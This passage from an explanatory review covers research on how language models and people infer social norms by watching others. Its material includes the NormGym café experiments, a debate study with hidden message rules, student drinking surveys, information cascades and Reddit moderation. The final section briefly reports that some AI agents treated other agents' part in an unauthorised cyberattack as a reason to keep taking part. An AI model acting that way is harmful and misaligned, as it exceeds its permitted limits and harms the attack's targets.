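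GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average rating than the ratings of any of the 555 people. When the researchers rounded the predictions to whole numbers, the only ratings people could give, GPT-4.5 still beat 553 of them. With the same rounding, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 beat between 96 and 98.7 percent of the people.

The comparison favours the models, because they predicted an average while people gave their own opinions. A woman who can't stand whistling may rate it far below the average even if she knows that nobody else minds. Strimling and colleagues argue that people's ratings mostly report what they think the shared norm is, but acknowledge that future studies could ask people to predict the average too.

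The models also tended to make the same mistakes. GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 2.7 for reading in church, which people rated 6.4. Strimling and colleagues suspect that people were thinking of hymns and scripture, and that the models treated reading as something a person does alone.

Models are much less accurate about how norms differ between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with ratings by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. On average, the models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a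 newspaper.

Asking the models in the local language helped a little. But none of the four models recovered the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

Models can also be wrong about how people enforce norms. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) reports that models expect more punishment and intervention than people do. A learner with that expectation would treat silence as stronger evidence against a norm than it is. In the cafeteria, an observer who expected witnesses to object three times as often as they do would need only four unchallenged trays, rather than 14, to cancel the evidence from one objection.

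Better knowledge of recorded norms would still not help with a rule that one office invented last month. To test whether a model can learn such a rule by watching, researchers need norms it cannot have read about.

### Fifty invented norms

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented 50 norms for *NormGym*. Some restrict where agents may go, such as a ban on leaving by the left door. Others restrict how they move, such as a rule that they may move only on even-numbered turns. The rest set the shape of a queue or divide up seats, doors and space. For example, agents in orange shirts might have to leave by one door and agents in green by another. All 50 are silly rules in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' sense.

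The model controls a newcomer in a simulated café, drawn as a grid, with six to ten agents in all. Simple programs control the others, and at least one ignores the norm so the newcomer can see violations. A red cross appears for one step on any agent that breaks the norm. The newcomer earns 10 points for each goal it completes, such as reaching the counter, and loses 20 for each violation. For 200 steps, the model chooses moves and writes down its best guess at the norm.

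The tests that follow use the model's final guess, which it can no longer revise. Each norm has three new episodes in the café and three elsewhere, such as in a bank or a library. Li and colleagues arranged every episode so that an agent taking the shortest route would break the norm. The model succeeds only if it completes both its goals without a violation.

The table gives success rates in the café, in percent.

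| | Where agents may go | How they move | Queues | Sharing seats, doors and space | All norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| Best person for each norm | 100 | 100 | 88 | 67 | 88 |

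Opus 5 did almost as well in unfamiliar places, succeeding in 51.3 percent of episodes. Four smaller open models succeeded in at most 3.3 percent of café episodes.

The models' main difficulty was finding the norm. Opus 5 completed 95.7 percent of its goals if violations are ignored, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm.

Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, so about four people tried each norm, and Li and colleagues reported only the best result for each norm. The human result therefore shows that people can do the task, but not how well a typical person does it. The average across all attempts could be much lower, so these results don't show whether Opus 5 is worse at the task than most people.

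Li and colleagues also trained ordinary reinforcement learners for a million steps, with a separate learner for each norm. The two versions succeeded in 8.0 and 12.7 percent of café episodes. They waited on more than half of their steps, which avoids most penalties but doesn't move an agent closer to the counter.

The language models had an easier task than a real newcomer in one respect, because they were told that the group followed a norm and that a red cross marked a violation. A real newcomer has to work out whether there is a norm at all, and which action a glare is a response to.

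### Real norms with invented ones attached

A model can succeed in these tests while inferring rules that don't exist. Li and colleagues split each model's final guess into separate rules and had GPT-5.6 Sol classify them. Of the rules Opus 5 wrote down, 43 percent were spurious and another 29 percent only repeated its instructions. For one queueing norm, Opus 5 correctly described how the queue bent to the left, but added an exit route and several areas to keep out of.

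Oldenburg and Tan's learner also tended to adopt false norms along with the real ones it found. In both cases, following an extra prohibition does the learner little harm as long as it can still finish its task. It could do more harm in a real café, where a robot that stopped at an imaginary boundary might block everyone else's way.

### Learning from other people's mistakes

Li and colleagues also tracked the models' guesses over the 200 steps, using GPT-5.6 Sol to score how close each guess was to the real norm. Thirty people reviewed a sample of the scores and agreed with about 70 percent of them. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly for about 50 steps and then hardly at all, although the models kept breaking the norm and being penalised.

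A model's guesses improved most after its own violations, less after it saw others commit violations, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. Most human participants reported relying on watching others, or equally on that and their own violations.

A good learner would also show some of this difference. One act of compliance, such as one diner not whistling, is usually weak evidence of a norm. But a cross on another agent's head is as informative as a cross on the learner's own, at least if the learner can see what the other agent did.

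The models tested by Li and colleagues might have learned more from others' violations if they had been given a full record of everyone's penalties. According to the published prompts, each model had a written memory of its last ten steps, including whether it had been penalised, and of up to five of its older violations. For other agents, the memory listed only their positions. A cross on another agent appeared only in the picture for that step, so the model had no later record of it unless it had mentioned the cross in its own notes.

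Limited memory does not explain every failure. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol decided that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves, about three per step, and none received a cross. The model could therefore have found a counterexample in almost any recent picture. Even if the community punished only one violation in five, the chance of all 173 going unpunished would be less than one in a trillion. GPT-5.6 Sol kept this rule until step 96, when it was penalised for one of its own moves.

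### Training a model to infer norms

Li and colleagues tried to improve a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, by fine-tuning it (training it further on a particular task). They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, using several kinds of exercise. These included picking the norm from a list, choosing a permitted action, and judging whether somebody else's action was a violation.

The model got much better at the exercises, even with norms it had not seen in training. Its accuracy at judging violations rose from 53.4 to 79.9 percent, where guessing would give 50. But little of this improvement carried over to the café. The best training combined choosing actions with judging others, and raised the success rate there from 0 to 13.7 percent (7 of 51 episodes). Training on judgement alone left it at zero. Even after training, the model's guesses barely changed when it saw other agents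 comply or receive penalties.

The model was small and trained briefly, so a larger one might gain more. Still, the result shows that a model can learn to recognise violations in prepared examples without learning to use them when it has to find a norm itself.

### A debate with a hidden entry rule

In *Reading the Room*, two background agents, both running GPT-5 Nano, discuss difficult exam questions and follow a hidden norm. A newcomer running a weaker model, Gemma 3 4B, would get more answers right if it could read their reasoning. The background agents share their reasoning if the newcomer's message follows the norm, and sanction violations by replying only "No response."

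All 48 norms concern the form of a message. One requires a lightning-bolt emoji, another requires replacing "a" with the made-up word "velmish", and another requires an answer of fewer than 30 words. Over 50 questions, the newcomer mostly watches at first and gradually takes part more often.

A newcomer that had only a memory of the last ten debates rarely followed the norm, even when it ran a version of Claude Sonnet. But its instructions never mentioned a norm, only that it should find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others were unwilling to talk. To follow the norm, it would have had to realise that a missing emoji could be the reason for the silence, which many people might not guess either.

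The researchers then added a norm-inference module, a separate model that rewrites the newcomer's message before it is sent. They built four kinds:

- **Direct Edit** reads transcripts of the background agents' conversations and edits the message to match their patterns. It never states a rule.
- **Infer + Edit** describes the norm in a sentence or two, then edits the message to fit the description.
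- **Contrastive** compares the background agents' messages with newcomer messages that met with a refusal, and looks for what the refused ones lack.
- **Theory of Mind** estimates what each background agent believes the norm to be and combines these estimates into a rule.

Direct Edit did best. Its messages followed the norm about 61 percent of the time on average. The model inside the module also mattered, with Gemma 4 31B averaging 69 percent across all four kinds, against 36 percent for Qwen3 8B and 35 percent for GPT-5 Nano. Infer + Edit reached 63 percent with Gemma but only 6 percent with Qwen, probably because a wrong description spoils every message the module edits afterwards.

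Norms that required simple insertions, such as a symbol or a fixed phrase, were the easiest to follow, at 61 percent, compared with an average of 17 percent for norms that required a word an exact number of times. These figures depend on both finding a norm and carrying it out, so a module might know that "true" must appear exactly twice and still fail by miscounting.

Some differences had little to do with the difficulty of the rule. When the norm required messages to begin with a made-up word, Direct Edit using Qwen complied 62 percent of the time for "gramblix" but less than 2 percent of the time for "zorbax". The instructions were sometimes a handicap too. The researchers told the Theory of Mind module to ignore the length of messages, although two of the norms limited length.

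### Copying the quirks along with the norm

In a further experiment, the background agents also had personal quirks. The norm might require a smiley face, while one agent wrote in lowercase and another used a lot of exclamation marks. No agent refused to answer a newcomer who left the quirks out.

The modules often copied the quirks anyway. In one case the norm was to include a lightning bolt, and the quirks were a star, the word "side" and the word "velmish". The Theory of Mind module inferred that every message must contain all four. It also assigned them made-up purposes, such as marking paragraphs with the lightning bolt and secondary points with the star.

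In general, the better a module followed the norm, the more quirks it copied, and many modules copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. Contrastive and Theory of Mind, which the researchers designed to attend to refusals, copied somewhat less. This is over-imitation, as in the experiments with children, but the reasons may be different. The researchers told Direct Edit to match the patterns in the transcripts, so it was following instructions when it copied quirks such as a star that appeared in half the messages.

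Copying everything was also a good way to get an answer. A newcomer that included the lightning bolt, the star, "side" and "velmish" satisfied the norm, and the unnecessary parts did it almost no harm. To discourage copying, the researchers limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words, told the modules about the limit, and gave the background agents long-winded quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out the reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. A newcomer that copied the sonnet would use up perhaps half its words before starting on the question.

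The newcomer then answered fewer questions correctly and followed the norm less often with nearly every module and model. Both measures fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, previously the best model. *Reading the Room* interprets this as a failure to stop copying because the falls were largest for the combinations that had copied most before, but this evidence is indirect. The long quirks also filled the transcripts that the modules had to read, and may have made a single emoji harder to notice.

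*Reading the Room* contrasts this with research in which preschoolers copied fewer unnecessary actions when copying had a drawback. But the children in Zhao's experiment kept copying actions that looked like a ritual despite the drawback, and writing a sonnet before every answer looks rather like a ritual too. The modules failed more clearly by not using the refusals to find out which behaviour mattered.

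### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Li and colleagues also tested for copying and got a more encouraging result. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded every time and gave all the background agents a pointless habit that nobody enforced. The agents all left by the same door for some norms and paused after every move for others. GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms.

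The frequency of the behaviour cannot explain the difference. Every background agent in the café had the pointless habit, while each quirk in the debate belonged to an individual, so a learner that relied on frequency alone should have been more easily misled in the café.

Frequency was also of little help in the debate, because the community had only two background agents. Suppose, as in the cafeteria, that 90 percent of people follow a norm and 30 percent would do the same thing without one. If one of the two agents uses a star, the evidence against a star norm is only 2.3 to 1. If one of ten agents did, it would be about 13 million to 1. More messages from the same two agents would add little, just as watching one diner eat more meals would.

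According to the appendix on the Theory of Mind module, the modules also received the background agents' messages in one pool, without the speakers' names. The Theory of Mind module was supposed to infer what each agent believed, but it could not easily tell who had written what. However, the researchers told both it and Contrastive that the background agents consistently followed the norm, so a single background message without a star should have ruled out a star norm.

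The sanctions were much easier to use in the café than in the debate. The red cross marked one agent at one step, and the newcomer was always testing the pointless habit of pausing without meaning to. If it moved twice in a row and no cross appeared, pausing was not compulsory. In the debate, a refusal applied to a whole message, so the newcomer could discover that the star was unnecessary only by sending a message with the lightning bolt and no star, and getting an answer. A newcomer that copied everything from the start would never have sent that message.

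The two studies also measured different things. *Reading the Room* counted how often the newcomer copied a quirk, whereas Li and colleagues counted how often it completed its goals without violating a norm. An agent in their café test that obeyed the real norm but also copied a quirk, such as pausing after every move, could still have scored 100 percent. The café test also used a much stronger model, and Li and colleagues chose its norms because the model had already mastered them.

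The main text of *NormGym* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the habit for the norm. But according to the appendix, the habit seems to have interfered with what the model learned on the two norms where its success fell, both of which banned a door. For one of these norms, the model took the other agents' pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the ban on the bottom door. Together with the spurious rules in Opus 5's guesses, this suggests that strong models also turn irrelevant behaviour into rules, though less often than the modules in the debate did.

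Researchers could settle much of this by adding one strong model to a debate among ten named speakers. They could give a quirk to one speaker in some runs and to all ten in others, and count how often the model copies it. A model that distinguishes norms from habits should drop the quirk in both cases after leaving it out and still receiving an answer.

### What remains untested

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon are newer than any model tested in these two studies. The module averages in *Reading the Room* come from three fairly small models, so they are weak evidence of what Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would do in the same debate.

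Neither study tested the models on familiar kinds of norm in an unfamiliar place, where they could combine their training with new observations. A model that can roughly predict what people want from a café should need fewer observations to infer that they are refraining from some of it. But if its training text is mostly about American cafés, it may also be slower to detect a different local rule.

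## Field and survey evidence that behaviour can misstate a norm

The researchers who built the simulated café chose the norm its customers followed and could make sure the newcomer saw violations as well as compliance. In real groups, people misjudge what others think, copy whoever went first and break rules they believe in, and a newcomer sees some members far more often than others. Surveys help measure these problems because respondents can report what they think as well as what they do.

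### Students and drinking

Students at an American university may approve of heavy drinking less than a newcomer watching their parties might conclude. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) describes a 1986 survey by Perkins and Berkowitz in which students chose which of five statements was closest to their own view. Almost two-thirds chose a moderate one, that getting drunk occasionally is okay if it doesn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20 percent chose either of the two more permissive statements. But when the same students chose a statement to represent the general attitude on campus, over 60 percent picked one of those two.

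Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately reject something but wrongly believe that the others accept it. For example, a student with doubts about drinking sees other students drink but can't see that they have doubts too, and he hides his own by drinking with them.

Schroeder and Prentice measured the same kind of gap among 143 new students at Princeton. On a scale from 1 to 11, the students rated their own comfort with students' drinking habits at 6.98 on average and guessed that the average Princeton student's was 7.76. The gap is modest, and the comparison is imprecise because older students may really have been more comfortable than new ones. The students had only just arrived, so they can't have based their guesses mainly on watching other people at Princeton. Four to six months later, their own comfort had hardly changed, at 7.06, but their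 estimate for the average student had fallen to 7.31. Living among other students may have made their estimates more accurate. That doesn't always happen, since an earlier Princeton study found a gap in a sample drawn from all four years.

Whether the newcomer at the party is mistaken about the norm depends on how a norm is defined. If a norm is what members approve of, she is mistaken, because she has overestimated their approval of drinking. On Bicchieri's definition, though, a norm of drinking could exist without much private support. The newcomer would then predict members' behaviour correctly but still be wrong about what they want.

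### Correcting the mistake

If students drink partly because they misjudge each other's views on drinking, telling them so might make them drink less. Schroeder and Prentice tested this with discussion groups for new students. Some groups discussed the gap between students' own views and the views they ascribed to others, while the rest discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. Months later, students in the first set of groups reported having 3.10 drinks a week, compared with 5.05 for the others. The difference was only just statistically significant, and the drinking was self-reported.

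Better estimates of other people's comfort don't explain it either, because they improved about equally in both conditions. Schroeder and Prentice suggest that the discussion weakened the pressure to conform. A student who knows that some of her friends have doubts may find it easier to drink less, even if her view of the average student hasn't changed.

Larger studies have been less encouraging. Cochrane's *Social norms interventions are not effective enough on their own* reviewed 70 trials with 44,958 students. After four months or more, students given information about their peers' drinking drank 0.9 fewer drinks a week, from a starting level of 13.7. The reviewers considered this too small to matter in practice.

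Van Roozendaal, Derickx and colleagues (2024), in *Process and outcome evaluation of a social norms approach intervention*, studied a campaign at the University of Antwerp that spread accurate figures on student drinking through social media and 10,000 reusable cups. Afterwards, Antwerp students gave lower estimates of other students' drinking than did a comparison group of students in Ghent. The campaign had no detectable effect on their own drinking (an estimated 0.3 fewer glasses a week, with a confidence interval from 2.1 fewer to 1.5 more). Only 36 percent of the Antwerp students had seen the campaign, so the study was a weak test of the figures' effect.

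The Antwerp campaign partly corrected the misperception, so these disappointing results don't show that it never existed. They suggest that students have other reasons to drink, such as enjoying it. A learner that attributed all the drinking to a shared norm would overestimate the norm's influence.

### Rules that few people support

People can also publicly follow a rule they dislike even when they know that others dislike it too. *Norm Dynamics* (Gelfand, Gavrilets and Nunn, 2023) distinguishes pluralistic ignorance, a mistake about other people's beliefs, from preference falsification, in which people misrepresent their own preferences to fit in or avoid criticism. An observer would have trouble distinguishing the two from each other or from sincere support.

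Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found pluralistic ignorance among about 500 young married men in Riyadh. In private, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many of the others agreed. The researchers then told half the men the true figure. Of these, 32 percent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 percent of the rest. Someone who only counted how many wives worked outside the home might have concluded that most husbands objected.

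Sanctions may also mislead an observer about whether people support a norm. People who privately disagree with a norm may still criticise those who break it, because they want their neighbours to think they support it. Rebukes are therefore better evidence that a norm exists than that people privately support it.

### Following whoever went first

Copying makes a crowd's behaviour weaker evidence than its size suggests, and people sometimes have good reason to copy. In an information cascade, people ignore their own information because the choices of those who went before them seem to be better evidence.

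In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) produced cascades with two urns. One held two light balls and one dark ball, and the other held two dark balls and one light ball. The experimenters secretly picked an urn. Participants took turns drawing a ball from that urn, looking at the ball privately, putting it back and announcing which urn they thought had been picked. They earned money for a correct answer.

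Suppose the first two people both draw light balls and name the mostly light urn. Each light ball favours that urn by 2 to 1, so together they favour it by 4 to 1. If the third person draws a dark ball, the odds fall only to 2 to 1, and she should still name the light urn. Everyone after her should do the same, whatever they draw. Ten people may then give the same answer because of the first two balls. If the urn is the mostly dark one, the first two draws will both be light one time in nine, and everyone will then name the wrong urn.

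Real participants often behaved this way, forming cascades in 41 of the 56 rounds in which earlier choices gave them reason to ignore their own draw.

In a cafeteria full of newcomers, the first two people might return their trays. The third may then decide that there is probably a rule and return hers, and so may everyone behind her. A learner that knew the order in which people acted could give most weight to the first few and so avoid being misled.

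### The people everyone sees

A newcomer also doesn't see a random sample of the group. Suppose 10 percent of students drink heavily and go to five parties a week, while the rest go to one. At an average party, 36 percent of the guests will be heavy drinkers, so a newcomer who counted guests perfectly would still overestimate the share of heavy drinkers among all students more than threefold. She could correct for this by recognising people and counting each person once, if she went to enough parties to meet everyone.

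This may partly explain why students overestimate each other's drinking. Van Roozendaal and colleagues cite a survey in which almost 52 percent of Flemish students thought the average student got drunk at least once a week, while only 11 percent of students did. The Daily Princetonian's *Students overestimate alcohol abuse* (2005) reports similar overestimates in research by Perkins and Michael Haines on more than 75,000 students at 130 American colleges and universities.

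Well-connected people can also make a behaviour look more common than it is. If one person in a group of ten is everybody's only friend, and that person smokes, then the other nine will each find that all their friends smoke. Lerman, Yan and Wu (2016), in *The "Majority Illusion" in Social Networks*, studied this effect in real networks. In a network of political blogs, they assigned a behaviour to 20 percent of the blogs. When they assigned it to the best-connected ones, most neighbours had the behaviour for as many as 60 to 70 percent of blogs. Because they chose which blogs had it, the result shows how large the illusion can get, but not its usual size.

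### Rules that people hold and break

The opposite error is to miss a norm because people often break it, as an observer in the littered garage might have done.

On free-flowing motorways in Great Britain, about half of all cars exceed the speed limit. Suppose a learner expects 90 percent of drivers to stay within the limit if there is a norm of obeying it, and 30 percent to do so without one. If five of the first ten cars are speeding, the learner will find odds of 69 to 1 against the norm. If it expects only 50 percent to obey under the norm, the same ten cars give odds of 2.4 to 1 in favour. So the learner needs to know how well people follow this particular norm, and compliance with other norms may be a poor guide.

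The learner can find out more by comparing roads. If drivers go more slowly where the limit is lower, on roads that are otherwise alike, the limit is influencing them even if most of them exceed it. But they may only be worried about fines. Their real norm may also differ from the law, if they tolerate anyone who is slightly over the limit and disapprove of those who weave through traffic at twice everyone else's speed. To identify that norm, the learner would have to see whom drivers blame, or ask them.

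### What Reddit moderators remove

Researchers can still infer norms from large populations when there is a good record of enforcement. The website Reddit has over a million communities, called subreddits. Each has moderators who can remove comments, and about half have no written rules. *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) used removed comments to identify which norms most communities shared and which belonged to only a few.

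The researchers recorded public comments as people posted them, because removal erases the text, and checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. Over ten months, they collected 4.6 million removed comments. They excluded replies to other removed comments, since moderators often delete a whole conversation along with the comment that started it. Further filtering left 2.8 million removed comments from 100 subreddits.

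For each subreddit, they trained a classifier to tell removed comments from an equal number that had stayed up. They then ran all 100 classifiers on every removed comment to predict which subreddits' moderators would have removed it. These predictions stood in for an experiment that would have been hard to run, posting the same comment in all 100 subreddits.

Chandrasekharan and colleagues treated a comment as breaking a macro norm, one that most of the communities shared, if at least 96 of the 100 classifiers predicted its removal. To find more local norms, they grouped subreddits whose classifiers made similar predictions. This produced six groups and left four subreddits ungrouped. They then looked for comments for which the classifiers in one group predicted removal and the others did not. A program sorted the comments into topics, and three people read examples from each topic and described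 the rule the comments seemed to break. They could not identify a rule for 32 of the 100 topics.

They identified 8 macro norms, 21 norms shared by groups of subreddits and 15 specific to single subreddits. The macro norms included bans on racist or homophobic hate speech, misogynistic slurs and personal attacks. Some groups of subreddits removed personal anecdotes or comments that only said thank you. The science forum r/askscience removed high-school-level theories.

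The method could separate shared norms from local ones because it held the comment fixed and varied the community. A learner that pooled all 100 subreddits would have learned that most thank-you comments stay up, but not that some subreddits find them unwelcome.

The macro norms are more convincing than the local ones. The classifiers had an average F1 score of 71.4 percent, which combines the share of removed comments a classifier catches with the share of its predicted removals that are correct. On these balanced data, a classifier that predicted removal every time would score about 67 percent. Agreement among 96 such classifiers is much better evidence than any one prediction, though they could share a mistake, such as reacting to every swear word. The local norms depend on disagreements between classifiers, which errors can easily produce. One of them is a norm against excessive hedging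 in a group of 43 subreddits that includes forums on American football, anime and depression, and it is hard to believe that moderators in all of them objected to hedging.

The method also finds only what moderators enforce. Chandrasekharan and colleagues note that a norm nobody breaks leaves no removals, so the classifiers can't learn it. Moderators also miss violations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) used classifiers to find likely violations of the macro norms and had paid workers check a sample of them. It estimated that about 6 percent of comments in 2016 broke these norms, and found that moderators had removed only about one in twenty of those comments.

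Moderators are also a small part of each community, and they may enforce rules that other members don't share. For example, one of the macro norms was against abusing or criticising moderators, which they had an obvious interest in enforcing. The same doubt applies to the waiters in the simulated restaurant.

A newcomer has less evidence than the researchers did, because she can read the violations that moderators missed but not the text of those they removed.

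### Paying people to predict each other's answers

Researchers can also ask people about norms directly, but people may give answers that make them look good, or report their own opinion instead of the group's. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, dealt with this by paying for agreement. Participants read about a situation and rated how socially appropriate each possible action was. They earned extra money if their rating of a randomly chosen action matched the most common rating in their session. A participant who sees nothing wrong with an action, but knows that most people disapprove of it, is therefore more likely to earn the money by rating it inappropriate.

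Krupka and Weber compared the ratings with behaviour in the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with a stranger. In one version, the dictator starts with $10 and can give some away. In another, both people start with $5, and the dictator can give or take. A dictator can end up with all $10 in either version, but participants rated taking the stranger's $5 as less appropriate than declining to share. Dictators also ended up with all $10 less often when they had to take the stranger's money to get it. A model in which people care about both money and the rated norms predicted how behaviour changed across several versions of the game.

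The ratings therefore helped to explain behaviour that the final sums of money could not. The behaviour did not match the ratings exactly, because some dictators kept money they could have shared, even though others considered this inappropriate. An observer who took the most common choice as the norm would have mistaken the way people weighed money against the norm for the norm itself.

Ratings do not explain why a norm differs from one situation to another. In *A Theory of Injunctive Norms*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2020) try to derive these differences from the available choices. In their model, a person is dissatisfied with an outcome to the extent that other possible outcomes would have given them more. The most appropriate outcome is the one with the least total dissatisfaction.

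Suppose a dictator can give a stranger $0, $5 or $10 out of $10. If he gives nothing, the stranger misses out on $5 in one alternative and $10 in the other, for a total dissatisfaction of 15. If he gives $5, he and the stranger each miss out on $5 in one alternative, for a total of 10. Now suppose he could also take $5 of the stranger's own money. The table gives the total dissatisfaction with each choice.

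| Dictator's choice | Without the option to take | With the option to take |
|---|---|---|
| Take $5 | – | 30 |
| Give nothing | 15 | 20 |
| Give $5 | 10 | 20 |
| Give $10 | 15 | 30 |

Adding the option to take money from the stranger makes giving nothing as appropriate as giving $5, which is the norm without that option. This simple version of the model ignores the stranger's claim to her own money, which Kimbrough and Vostroknutov handle by giving more weight to an owner's losses. But it fits experiments by the economist John List, in which people gave less when they could also take. The extra option had changed what counted as decent, but an observer might have thought that the people who had it were meaner.

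Krupka and Weber's method pays people to predict each other's answers, so if they all share a mistaken belief about the group, they can earn money by repeating it. For example, students who wrongly thought their classmates approved of heavy drinking would rate it as appropriate and be paid for matching each other. To detect pluralistic ignorance, researchers also need to ask people privately what they themselves think, as Perkins and Berkowitz did.

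### When the crowd includes AI agents

Some members of an observed group may now be programs. Chandrasekharan and colleagues removed about 100,000 comments by AutoModerator, Reddit's moderation program, from their data before looking for norms. Programs like that are easy to recognise, but AI agents that write and act much like people may not be.

AI agents may learn from each other. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that some agents had treated other agents' participation in an unauthorised cyberattack as a reason to keep taking part.

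Agents that run on the same model are likely to share its habits and mistakes, so a thousand of them may provide little more evidence of a norm than one agent observed a thousand times. A learner would need to know which agents share a model to weigh their agreement, and would also have to determine whether the agents belong to the group at all. If the goal is to infer what the people in a community approve of, the agents' behaviour is relevant only as far as those people have accepted it or objected to it.
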